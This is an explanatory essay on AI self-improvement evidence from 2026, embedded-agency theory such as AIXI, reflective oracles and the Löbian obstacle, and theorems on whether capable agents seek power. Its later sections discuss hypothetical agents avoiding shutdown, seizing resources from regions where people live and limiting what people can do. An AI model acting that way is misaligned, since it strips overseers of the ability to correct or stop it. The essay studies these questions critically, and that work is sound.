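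Suppose that a 1% gain in efficiency raises the rate of discovery by 0.5% directly and also makes AI 2% more capable, and that each 1% of capability raises the rate of discovery by 0.2%. The rate then rises by 0.5 + 2 × 0.2, or 0.9%, in total. Because this is less than 1%, growth gradually slows. If each 1% of capability raised the rate by 0.3% instead, the total would be 1.1% and growth would accelerate.

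Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the feedback by measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. They find that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Anthropic's staff reported that an intermediate model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. Even if that is true, a fourfold gain over 16 points is only about 9% a point, since 1.09 to the power of 16 is about 4. Reaching 15% a point would have required a ninefold gain.

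They conclude that the feedback was not yet strong enough, though it seemed to be getting stronger. The calculation is rough because they have almost no direct evidence of how capability affects research output, they think the fourfold figure is probably too high, and 9% is an average over a period in which the effect was rising.

Even if the total passed 1, a bottleneck could bring it down again. Suppose training a model has two stages of ten hours each and AI can speed up only one of them. Training still takes at least ten hours however fast that stage becomes, so the speed-up is at most twofold. Something like this has happened at Anthropic, where human code review has become the new bottleneck, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

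A shortage of chips could have the same effect, because some better algorithms help only in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which capability equals computing power multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and computing power. With a computing power of 10, raising efficiency from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising it further, even to 1,000, adds nothing until the company gets more chips.

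They also think any self-sustaining acceleration would probably first affect abilities that are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. AI could then improve very quickly at making AI algorithms more efficient while improving more slowly at most other work. Even so, they warn that a sudden rise in capability would leave less time to put safeguards in place.

### The evidence from 2026

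In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure of how much of its own AI research Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the work by August, up from less than 1% in February, and led or collaborated on more than 90%. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. Anthropic's measure does not capture how much faster the research advances as a result of Claude's work.

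In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported similar growth. Between March and October, the estimated share of tasks that the company's AI agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. OpenAI cautioned that some of the improvement may come from researchers' choices about which tasks to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026).

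Coming up with new research ideas seems to be harder for AI than carrying them out. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. Their best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The test covered only one paper, but OpenAI's researchers gave a similar account. Infobae reports that those who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with all its central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex.

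Smaller experiments have tested self-improvement more directly. Wen surveys them in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) and finds that systems can keep useful changes to themselves and, in limited settings, get better at producing further changes. The studies do not yet show improvement that reliably accelerates.

The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which studied Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a blog post by an OpenAI employee, quotes METR's main finding from November that by October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be 1.3 to 3 times, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, and METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounts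 for about 80% of the speed-up. If that means 80% of the extra progress, Anthropic would have improved its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without using its own AI.

Outsiders cannot check the 80%, because Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence from the public version. Salvaggio adds that Anthropic commissioned the study, which appeared shortly before the company's planned stock-market listing. METR ruled out additional computing power as the cause of the progress, but some sceptics cited by Hyperdimensional attribute the progress to spending on computing power, which is growing even faster than the models' abilities.

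A doubled rate of progress would be a large change, and more than Cunningham and colleagues could detect with their calculation two months earlier. But it does not show that p is above 1, because a one-time increase in c would also double the rate. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know whether progress keeps getting faster when the number of people and chips stays the same. Cunningham and colleagues have asked AI companies to publish how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. They found almost no public data on the last of these.

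## What changes when an agent is part of the world it reasons about?

AIXI's equation treats the agent as separate from its environment and assumes that nothing in the environment can change how the agent chooses. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) uses a common comparison to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons without believing that the game is simulating the player.

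A real AI system is an embedded agent. It runs on hardware that can overheat or lose power, and people can copy it, rewrite it or switch it off. It may also have to deal with other agents as complex as itself, and with successors it helps to build. AIXI's equation doesn't account for any of this, and theorists have proposed several ways to fix it.

### The anvil problem

Suppose a robot runs an approximation of AIXI. It has a camera, an arm, and a processor in a metal box beside it. Its hypotheses, like AIXI's, are programs that receive its actions as input. A good hypothesis will include the camera, because the observations depend on it, and will predict darkness if something crushes the camera. But it can leave out the box, because the program receives the actions as input whatever happens to the box.

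Suppose the robot earns 0.5 per round, 100 rounds remain, and dropping an anvil on the box would earn 1 this round. The robot calculates that dropping the anvil is worth 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5 and that leaving it alone is worth 50, so it drops the anvil and earns a total of 1.

AIXI can represent its own destruction in a limited way, since some of its programs stop responding, or give no more reward, once the anvil falls. But it has little reason to favour those programs, because destruction happens only once and the agent does not survive to learn from it. Seeing other robots break down might not help either, because AIXI does not regard its own actions as the output of a similar machine.

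An agent can learn more from damage that it survives. Designers could lower a robot's reward whenever its processor overheats, which would work like pain. If heat sometimes made its arm do something the robot had not chosen, the robot could also learn that heat makes the arm unreliable. Such patches would teach it to avoid familiar kinds of harm but might not protect it from a new kind.

### Why the true world is missing from the hypotheses

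The guarantees for Solomonoff induction depend on realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses. Without it, a Bayesian can become very confident of something false. Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent considers only the hypotheses that it lands heads 60% of the time or 40% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 60% hypothesis by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 tosses, heads or tails could easily be ahead by 100. The agent would then give odds of more than 10^17 to 1 in favour of a false hypothesis, and further tosses could later reverse them.

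An embedded agent cannot hold a complete model of its world, which includes the agent's own memory and everything else. Appel and Kosoy (2025) add in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that any set of hypotheses containing an exact description of physical law would be far too large to work with, because the physical world does vastly more computation than the agent.

Unlimited computing power does not remove the problem. AIXI considers only environments that a program can generate, and no program can generate the behaviour of another AIXI. If two AIXIs interact, neither one's hypotheses include its true environment, so the theorem that its predictions will become accurate no longer applies.

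Adding the missing agent to the list of hypotheses may not help. Suppose two players each put down a coin, and Anna wins if the coins match while Ben wins if they differ. If Anna expects heads from Ben, she plays heads. If Ben foresees this, he plays tails, so Anna has to consider tails, which changes her own choice. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues at Google, describes the same loop for Bayesian agents in general. Each time theorists add one agent's policy to the other's hypotheses, the other's best policy may change to one that is missing from the first agent's hypotheses. To avoid this loop, theorists need a set of hypotheses that already includes the best policies for agents who reason with that set.

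### Reflective oracles

Anna and Ben can predict each other consistently if each expects the other to choose at random with equal chances. Reflective oracles extend this solution to all programs. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced them in 2015 as idealised devices that answer questions of the form "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than p?", where the program may itself consult the oracle.

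An oracle can answer programs' questions about their own behavior without the contradiction behind Turing's halting theorem if it may answer some of them at random. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either definite answer would be wrong. But the oracle may answer at random when the probability exactly equals the threshold in the question, here one half. If it says yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, so the random answer is allowed. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that an oracle can be consistent in this way for all programs at once.

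A version of AIXI that uses such an oracle can include other agents like itself among its hypotheses, so realizability holds again. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. They note that one reflective oracle can be approximated by a program whose answers eventually settle on the right ones, which is a better result than anyone has proved for the original AIXI.

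The approach still assumes unlimited computing power, and Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how such an agent would treat its own improvement. All the agents must also share the same oracle, which in effect gives them predictions that are already consistent with one another. Real agents built by different companies would have to reach such predictions by themselves.

### Predicting oneself along with the world

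Meulemans and colleagues go further by removing the boundary between the agent and its environment. Each of their hypotheses is a "universe", a program that generates both the agent's actions and its observations. The agent therefore predicts its own behaviour, and its actions can be evidence about the rest of the world.

This matters most when the world contains similar agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting scores more whatever the other player does, so the standard advice is to defect. Now suppose an agent thinks the other player will make the same choice as it does with probability q. Its expected score is 3q if it cooperates and q + 5(1 − q) if it defects, so it should cooperate if q is above 5/7 (about 71%), as it would be if the other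 player were an exact copy.

The universal prior supports this reasoning because it gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions. If two agents each need a separate program of 1,000 bits, a universe that contains both takes about 2,000 bits to describe. If they run the same program, it takes little more than 1,000 bits. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the prior links agents to their surroundings in this way on every reference machine.

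Many decision theorists argue that a player should not base its choice on what that choice suggests about the other player's, since one does not cause the other. Meulemans and colleagues reply that treating a choice as an intervention from outside makes sense only for an agent that is separate from the world. They argue that an embedded agent would throw away useful evidence by doing so.

The reflective universal inductor is an alternative to reflective oracles. It is an ideal predictor for worlds that contain agents using that same predictor, and it has been proved to exist. A reflective oracle may assign arbitrary outputs to programs that never finish, whereas the inductor leaves those programs out. But all agents must have the same prior, and they may consult the predictor only a limited number of times per action. The agents therefore have to approximate the best plan, looking further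 ahead and more accurately over time.

The framework does not remove the problem of dogmatic priors, and may make it worse. An embedded agent can believe that departing from its usual policy would be a sign that it lives in a universe with little reward, so it never departs and never tests the belief. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic policies can be stable if the agents start with suitable beliefs. They also show that an agent that always plans a fixed number of steps ahead can fail to reach its best policy even when the true universe is among its hypotheses. They leave open how an agent could safely change its own decision procedure, and their ideal agents are not computable.

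### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed, starts from the opposite assumption, that the agent will never have a complete model of the world. It is the main technical component of Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, a research programme aimed at guarantees about agents in the style of learning theory. A hypothesis gives a set of probability distributions for each action instead of a single one, and it is correct as long as the true distribution stays within the set. That distribution can change every round, even in response to what the agent has done. A household robot might have precise probabilities for how cups and doors behave, but only ranges of probabilities for how people behave.

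The agent judges each action by its worst expected result within the set. Suppose a robot earns 1 each time it gets through a doorway. An automatic door opens with probability 0.6. At another door, a person lets the robot in with a probability somewhere between 0.4 and 0.9. A Bayesian agent that spread its belief evenly over that range would expect to earn 0.65 at the person's door and choose it. An infra-Bayesian agent compares the worst cases, 0.6 and 0.4, and chooses the automatic door.

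Regret measures how far an agent falls short of this worst-case standard while it is still learning. The standard is 600 over 1,000 rounds. Suppose the robot spends 100 of those rounds trying the other door. If the person lets it in 40% of the time, it earns an expected 580 and its regret is 20. If the person lets it in 90% of the time, it earns an expected 630, which is above the standard.

The agent need not stay pessimistic. Suppose it also considers the hypothesis that the person opens the door at least 80% of the time, and this hypothesis is true. The standard for that hypothesis is 800, and a robot that kept using the automatic door would fall 200 short. So an agent must find out whether the person is reliable if it is to have low regret under all its hypotheses.

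Appel and Kosoy prove general limits on regret, based on how much reward an agent must give up to tell its hypotheses apart. In one case, the task has S possible states and A actions, and restarts after each episode of H steps. Over T episodes, their bound grows in proportion to H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors, compared with H²(SAT²)^(1/3) for the best earlier bound. With 100 times as many episodes, the new bound on average regret per episode falls to a tenth of its current value, and the old one to a little over a fifth.

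The new bound is better only in the long run. If we ignore constants and logarithmic factors, then with 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, it becomes better than the old one after about 400 million episodes. In another case, where outcomes depend linearly on the action, Appel and Kosoy improve on Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) with a bound that grows in proportion to the number of dimensions instead of its square.

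These results bound how much experience an agent needs, but not how much computing time. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm for the restarting task is not efficient, and they left open whether a fast one could match its regret. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) also addresses computing time. Restarting tasks also avoid the problem of permanent mistakes. If the agent's sets are so wide that every action might lead to disaster, worst-case planning gives it no reason to prefer any action over another.

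Kosoy addressed the anvil problem more directly in 2021 with infra-Bayesian physicalism. In this theory, a hypothesis describes the world, including which programs it runs, without giving the agent a special place in it. The agent looks for its own program among those the world runs. If an anvil crushes the processor, that program stops running, and the agent can take this into account when it plans. The theory is very abstract, and its original form has the odd consequence that an agent can never count the running of a program as bad, even if the program involves suffering.

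### Probabilities for unproved mathematics

An agent with limited computing power is also uncertain about facts that follow from what it already knows. For example, it may know the definition of pi without knowing whether a very distant digit is a 7. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty because it gives every provable statement a probability of 1 from the start. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI proposed logical induction, a way to assign sensible probabilities to such statements before finding a proof.

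"Logical Induction" describes an imaginary market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays $1 if it turns out to be true, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. Each trader is a program, and the time it takes to choose its trades grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of days passed. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is a way of setting prices that no such trader can exploit.

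Suppose that each day the market offers a share that pays $1 if some distant digit of pi is a 7, long before anyone can calculate that digit, and that it keeps pricing these shares at 8 cents. As far as anyone can tell, a tenth of the digits are 7s, so a trader that buys 1,000 of these shares pays $80 and eventually receives about $100. The trader could make unlimited gains by continuing to buy, so a logical inductor's prices must move towards 10 cents.

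Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can set such prices. It goes through the list of possible traders, gives each one a limited budget, and finds prices at which they cannot profit as a group. As with reflective oracles, the proof relies on finding a point at which all the responses are consistent with one another. The resulting probabilities eventually obey the usual laws of probability, and the inductor learns to trust its own later judgements. Appel and Kosoy's method for learning imprecise hypotheses also imitates a prediction market.

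The logical induction program is far too slow to use, and its guarantees apply only eventually, with no useful limit on how long that takes. It also assigns probabilities to statements without providing a way to choose actions. An agent that used it to make choices would still need a way to work out what would have happened if it had chosen differently, including when it can predict its own choice.

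### The Löbian obstacle

Some of the hardest questions arise when an agent builds a successor. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described one of them in 2013 as the Löbian obstacle. It concerns a system that acts only on proof:

1. The system takes an action only if it can prove from a set of axioms, S, that the action is safe.
2. It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. It cannot check all the successor's actions in advance, since the successor will find proofs that it has not found itself.
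3. To approve the successor, it therefore has to prove from S that, for each possible action, if S proves the action safe, then it is safe.
4. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if a system like S can prove "if S proves this statement, then it is true", S can already prove the statement itself.
5. So the system can approve its successor in this way only if S proves that every possible action is safe, including the dangerous ones.

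Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem extends this limit to individual statements, since such a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" only for statements it can already prove.

The system can trust a successor that uses weaker axioms. If its own axioms are S plus "whatever S proves is true", it can approve a successor that uses S alone. That successor can approve only something weaker than itself. A system that starts with ten extra axioms of this kind could approve ten generations, each less able to trust its successor than the one before.

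A logical inductor's trust in its future judgements makes the obstacle less severe, because the inductor relies on probabilities instead of proofs. But trusting a later belief doesn't show that a successor will act safely. The obstacle also doesn't directly apply to a system that never relied on proof. For example, engineers approve new software after testing it, and people hand over important work without proving that their successors' reasoning is sound.

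### The Gödel machine

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a design that does rely on proof. His Gödel machine starts with any program for its task and a second program that searches for proofs. The axioms describe the machine's hardware, its code, known properties of the environment and the utility to be maximised. The machine can rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher, but only after proving that making the change now has a higher expected utility than continuing to search.

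Unlike AIXI, the Gödel machine represents itself as part of the world, so it could in principle prove that it should not drop an anvil on its processor. Schmidhuber proved that each change the machine makes to its own code is the best choice given its axioms, because the machine first compares making the change with continuing to search for a better one. But the machine will miss any improvement whose benefit it can't prove, and if its axioms describe the hardware wrongly, its proofs may be worthless.

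The Löbian obstacle limits which improvements a self-rewriting machine can prove are good. Much of the benefit of a faster proof searcher that uses the same axioms, for example, would come from later rewrites. To show that those rewrites will be good, the machine has to show that whatever its axioms prove is true. It can more easily approve a change that doesn't require showing this, such as a faster way to multiply numbers.

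Practical systems replace the proofs with tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, changes its own code and uses test results to choose which versions to develop further. It raised its success rate on a set of real programming problems from 20% to 50%. Testing avoids the Löbian obstacle but does not guarantee anything about untested cases.

### Will small changes be enough?

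MIRI's researchers used these problems to argue that powerful AI could fail in ways that don't show up in weaker systems. A robot that can't reach its processor never has to reason about damaging it, and a program that can't write software never has to choose a successor. A design that handles these situations badly could therefore pass every test until the system was capable enough to do serious harm. If the system then replaced itself with one that had slightly different goals, its designers might not get a chance to correct the mistake.

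This argument requires a system that is dangerous because it is capable enough to rewrite itself or build a successor, but not reliable enough to preserve what its designers wanted. A system that destroys its own processor is a failed product, and one that cannot trust any successor may stop improving. The theorems show that some ideal designs have no guarantee against this failure, but not how often it would occur in systems that learn from experience and testing.

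Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student at the University of Waterloo, thinks small changes to AIXI may be enough. He points out that people got by for thousands of years believing their minds were separate from their bodies, helped by rough safeguards such as pain. Many researchers also expect systems based on language models to reach human-level intelligence, although their standard training does nothing special to address embeddedness. Wyeth thinks building even one modestly superhuman system that shares human values is a more urgent safety problem than establishing trust between successive systems.

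His comparison with people is suggestive, but people can't make exact copies of themselves or rewrite their brains, and rough safeguards are most likely to fail for agents that can. Wyeth accepts that the original AIXI doesn't address self-improvement. He adds that he would welcome a proof that simple approximations of AIXI cannot improve themselves, because it might show how to build useful systems without that ability.

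Wyeth also complains that critics rarely prove their claims. For example, Christiano argued that AIXI would discover a computer in its world that already calculates its actions, conclude that its choices make no difference, and behave erratically. Wyeth replies that Hutter's hypotheses receive the actions as free input, so a program that also calculated them would only be longer. Whether an objection works can depend on details like this, so there is good reason to ask for theorems.

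Wyeth and Hutter study "joint AIXI", which uses Solomonoff induction to predict its actions and observations as a single sequence. This is the most direct way to make AIXI treat its own behaviour as part of the world, but theorists had generally assumed without proof that it would fail. One possible weakness is that a program can gain weight by predicting the agent's actions well, even if it predicts the environment poorly.

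They prove that joint AIXI's predictor can fail in an extremely simple environment, where each observation is a copy of the agent's action. For some sequences of actions, the predictor never settles on this rule, and the probability it gives to the whole series of observations falls towards zero. The original AIXI's predictor does not have this problem, because copying the action takes only a short program.

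Solomonoff induction normally reserves some probability for the sequence ending. A small change, rescaling the probabilities of the possible next symbols so that they always add up to 1, lets the predictor eventually learn any computable environment that involves no chance, whatever the agent does. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments that do involve chance, but nobody has settled the question.

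The failure may never occur in practice either, because the proof lets an adversary choose the actions, and joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence itself. The results support Wyeth's case that informal criticisms need checking, since the expected failure turned out to be real in one version and absent in a slightly different one. They give less support to his hope that small changes will be enough, because they cover prediction but not hardware damage or the agent's choice of successor.

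## Do the theorems show that capable agents will seek power?

AIXI maximises expected reward because Hutter defined it that way. Most AI systems are not designed this way, so people who expect capable systems to seek power usually argue in two steps. They first argue that any sufficiently capable agent will act as if it were maximising expected utility, and then that most utility functions make power worth having. The theorems behind the second step are more informative than those behind the first, and some of them hold even if the first step fails.

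### Expected utility and the money pump

The expected utility of an action is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose there is a 30% chance of rain, and an agent assigns a utility of 10 to staying dry without an umbrella, 8 to carrying one and 0 to getting wet. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 7, which is less than 8, so the agent carries the umbrella.

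In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent acts as if it were maximising expected utility whenever its preferences meet four conditions:

- **Completeness:** for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will choose a gamble between A and C over B when the chance of A is high enough, and B over the gamble when that chance is low enough.
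- **Independence:** if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and C to the same gamble with B in place of A.

The agent doesn't have to calculate any utilities, because the theorem only concerns the pattern of its choices.

Coherence arguments are meant to show that capable agents will meet these conditions, because agents that break them can be made to lose money. Suppose an agent prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana and an apple to a carrot, and will pay a penny for each trade it likes. If it starts with an apple and makes all three trades, it ends up with an apple again and is 3 pence poorer. A trader can repeat the cycle until the agent has no money left. The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky inspired the argument that developers will put so much work into making AI competent that weaknesses like this will disappear.

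### Can an agent break the rules and lose nothing?

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem describes agents that meet its conditions, but does not show that other agents will lose anything. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) denies that any theorem shows this, and also disputes the argument for completeness.

Suppose an agent cannot rank a holiday in France against one in Japan, and adding £100 to either would not make it prefer that one. A trader might persuade it to exchange France plus £100 for Japan, and then Japan for France without the money. But the agent can avoid this loss and keep its incomplete preferences by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already given up.

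Defenders can reply that, after its first exchange, an agent following this rule acts much as if it had ranked the holidays all along. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, treats preferences as dispositions to choose and suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to predict behaviour.

Bales finds a clearer gap in the case for continuity. An agent that regards some disaster as infinitely bad would pay a penny to avoid even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it. Nobody can use this preference to force a certain loss on the agent, though it may seem foolish.

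He also doubts that capable systems will avoid every money pump. Company boards face strong competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles. If Alice and Bob prefer plan X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Someone can exploit such a cycle only if they know about it and can offer the right trades. A fraudster would often find it easier to lie, and meeting all four conditions doesn't protect against lies. Perfect consistency also takes a great deal of computation, and developers could use the same effort to make the system better at its job.

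The best remaining version of the argument is that competition pushes systems towards consistency, especially in common situations and those where others could exploit them. Bales thinks this weaker claim is plausible. But a tendency towards consistency doesn't guarantee how close any system will come to maximising expected utility.

### Any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that coherence does not imply goal-directed behaviour. The fruit trader, for example, might value a banana at one o'clock more than an apple at one, a carrot at two more than a banana at two, and an apple at three more than a carrot at three. Its purchases would then maximise its utility, and its preferences would not form a cycle.

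The same method works for anything an agent might do, because we can assign a utility of 1 to its exact history of actions and 0 to every other history. A robot that twitches for ever maximises a function like this, and so does one that lets people switch it off. We therefore can't infer anything about what a system will do if we know only that it maximises some utility function.

Defenders can answer by restricting the utility functions. For example, if an agent cares only about how much fruit and money it has at the end, paying to return to the same apple is a mistake again. Bales agrees that such restrictions make the theory informative, but they need to be backed by evidence about how the system was built or what it is likely to want. Consistency alone doesn't justify them, since an agent whose only aim is to be switched off can meet all four conditions.

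### From useful to worth pursuing

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to survive, preserve its goals, improve itself and acquire resources. Nick Bostrom developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which is that agents with very different final goals will share many instrumental goals. An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues because it helps with other goals. For example, a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi can calculate more of them if it has more computers and nobody turns it off.

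*Instrumental divergence* (Gallow, 2024) questions the thesis's inference that agents will pursue what would help them achieve their goals. A billion pounds would help most people achieve their aims, yet few people try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take up their lives and probably fail. Whether an agent pursues something depends on what the attempt would require and how likely it is to succeed, as well as on the benefits. An agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and accumulate resources on the way.

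An argument about what agents will do therefore has to compare seeking power with the alternatives. The best-known theorems compare choices by the number of goals for which each is best.

### A definition of power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define the power of a state as an agent's ability to achieve a wide range of goals from there:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

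Here s is the agent's current state and R(s) is the reward in that state. V(s) is the largest total reward the agent can expect from s onwards, with later rewards discounted by γ. E is the average over a range of possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can't control. The factor in front turns the total into an average per round.

Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so its POWER is 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in either has a POWER of 2/3, because the higher of two such rewards is 2/3 on average. An agent that can choose among three states has a POWER of 3/4.

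### Counting reward functions

Suppose an agent has two actions. One leads to a single end state, shutdown, and the other lets it choose among three others. The agent stays in whichever end state it reaches and maximizes its long-run average reward. If the four rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each end state is equally likely to be the best, so the second action is optimal with probability 3/4 and shutdown with probability 1/4. If the second action led to 99 end states instead of three, it would be optimal with probability 99%.

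Turner and colleagues reach a similar result without assuming that rewards are independent. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 5, 2 and 0, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. The highest reward goes to shutdown in 6 of these and to another state in 18, so three times as many assignments favour the action with more options. When Turner and colleagues say that "most" reward functions favour an action, they mean that, for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards among the states favour that action as favour the alternative.

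Their theorem requires a symmetry in the environment. The larger set of options has to contain a copy of the smaller one, meaning that swapping the labels of some states turns everything the agent could do with the smaller set into something it could do with the larger. In the example, swapping shutdown with any of the other three end states is enough. The condition is easier to meet for agents that maximise long-run average reward, because only the states or cycles of states where they could end up have to match.

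Many environments meet this condition. In the video game Pac-Man, running into a ghost leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of other possibilities. Most ways of assigning rewards to these final situations make it best to avoid the ghost. Models often represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave, and in those models most reward functions also make it best to avoid shutdown.

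More POWER does not always make an action more likely to be optimal. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives an example in which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and is optimal with probability 1/3, while another leads to a POWER of 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3. POWER measures how much reward the agent can get on average, so an action that is rarely optimal can still lead to more POWER if it is much better than the alternative when it is optimal.

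The theorems cover optimal policies in environments with finitely many states, all fully visible to the agent. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents will accumulate resources at the expense of others if they care enough about the distant future.

### Agents that are not optimal

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that agents act optimally. It calls an agent's decision process retargetable if changing its settings, such as the reward function, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. In the example, swapping shutdown's reward with that of each of the three other end states turns any reward assignment that leads to shutdown into three that don't. No two of these swaps produce the same assignment, so at least three times as many assignments lead to other end states as lead to shutdown.

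This argument does not require the agent to choose well. An agent that always picked the end state with the lowest reward would also avoid shutdown in 18 of the 24 cases. So the second step can hold even if capable agents do not maximise expected utility.

Ability still matters, because an agent cannot be redirected to outcomes it cannot reach. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the learning algorithm DQN never leaves the first room, whatever the rewards are. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, explores well enough that a change in the rewards can send it elsewhere. Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable training methods to be easier to redirect. In 2022 they wrote that agents of the time could not learn the complex sequences of actions needed to resist their designers, and so were not dangerous.

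The results depend on whether rewards are assigned to actions or to final outcomes. Suppose the player in Montezuma's Revenge has five possible first moves, and four of them are fatal. If each move has its own reward and the agent picks the highest, four-fifths of the assignments favour a fatal move. If the rewards are for final outcomes instead, most assignments favour the safe move, because a living player can reach many more outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli reply that agents whose goals concern only their immediate actions are less useful. That is a good reason to focus on outcomes, but it is a claim about what developers will build, and the theorem does not establish it.

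### Keeping options open or taking control of people

An agent can keep its options open without reducing anyone else's, as a walker does by choosing a path with more forks. Turner and colleagues say they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why POWER-seeking agents would disempower others.

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argues that this gap is too large for the theorems to support predictions of catastrophe. Those predictions require many kinds of agent to pursue power so far that humanity would permanently lose control. Thorstad gives the example that he could use more money but would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which may seek power without wanting to destroy all their rivals. Gallow adds that disempowering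 people could even reduce an agent's options, since it might leave the agent with fewer others to interact with.

A 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares of MIRI comes closer to describing the danger. It divides the universe into regions, and the agent adds up the value it assigns to each. If the agent doesn't care what happens in a region, it will take the resources there whenever they are worth more elsewhere than what it uses up to take them. It may do so even if it does care. For example, if the state of the region where people live can change the agent's total by at most 10 points, and the region's resources would add 15 points elsewhere, the best plan includes taking them.

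Thorstad accepts the mathematics but finds the result unsurprising. If designers make the agent care a great deal about the region where people live, it will move resources into that region instead. They could also limit how much it values further gains, or have it ignore actions that people would probably judge catastrophic.

The best reply is that an agent can come into conflict with people without being hostile to them. People use resources that it could use, and they can switch it off. An agent with an open-ended goal therefore has some reason to limit what people can do, unless it cares enough about them or expects to lose more than it gains by trying. Thorstad's safeguards would work in the model, where the designer writes down how much the agent cares about each region. Developers do not write down a trained network's goals, so they would need another way to make the safeguards part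 of what it wants. But the reply depends on what the agent wants, how much power it already has, and whether cooperation would serve it better, and the theorems about keeping options open establish little about these.

### Goals drawn at random

Gallow asks what a perfectly rational agent would do if its desires were randomly sampled from all possible desires. He finds that it would be biased towards leaving less to chance, preserving its current desires, and choosing actions that allow more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. He counts a bias whenever one of *n* actions has more than a 1/*n* chance of being chosen, so some biases may be small.

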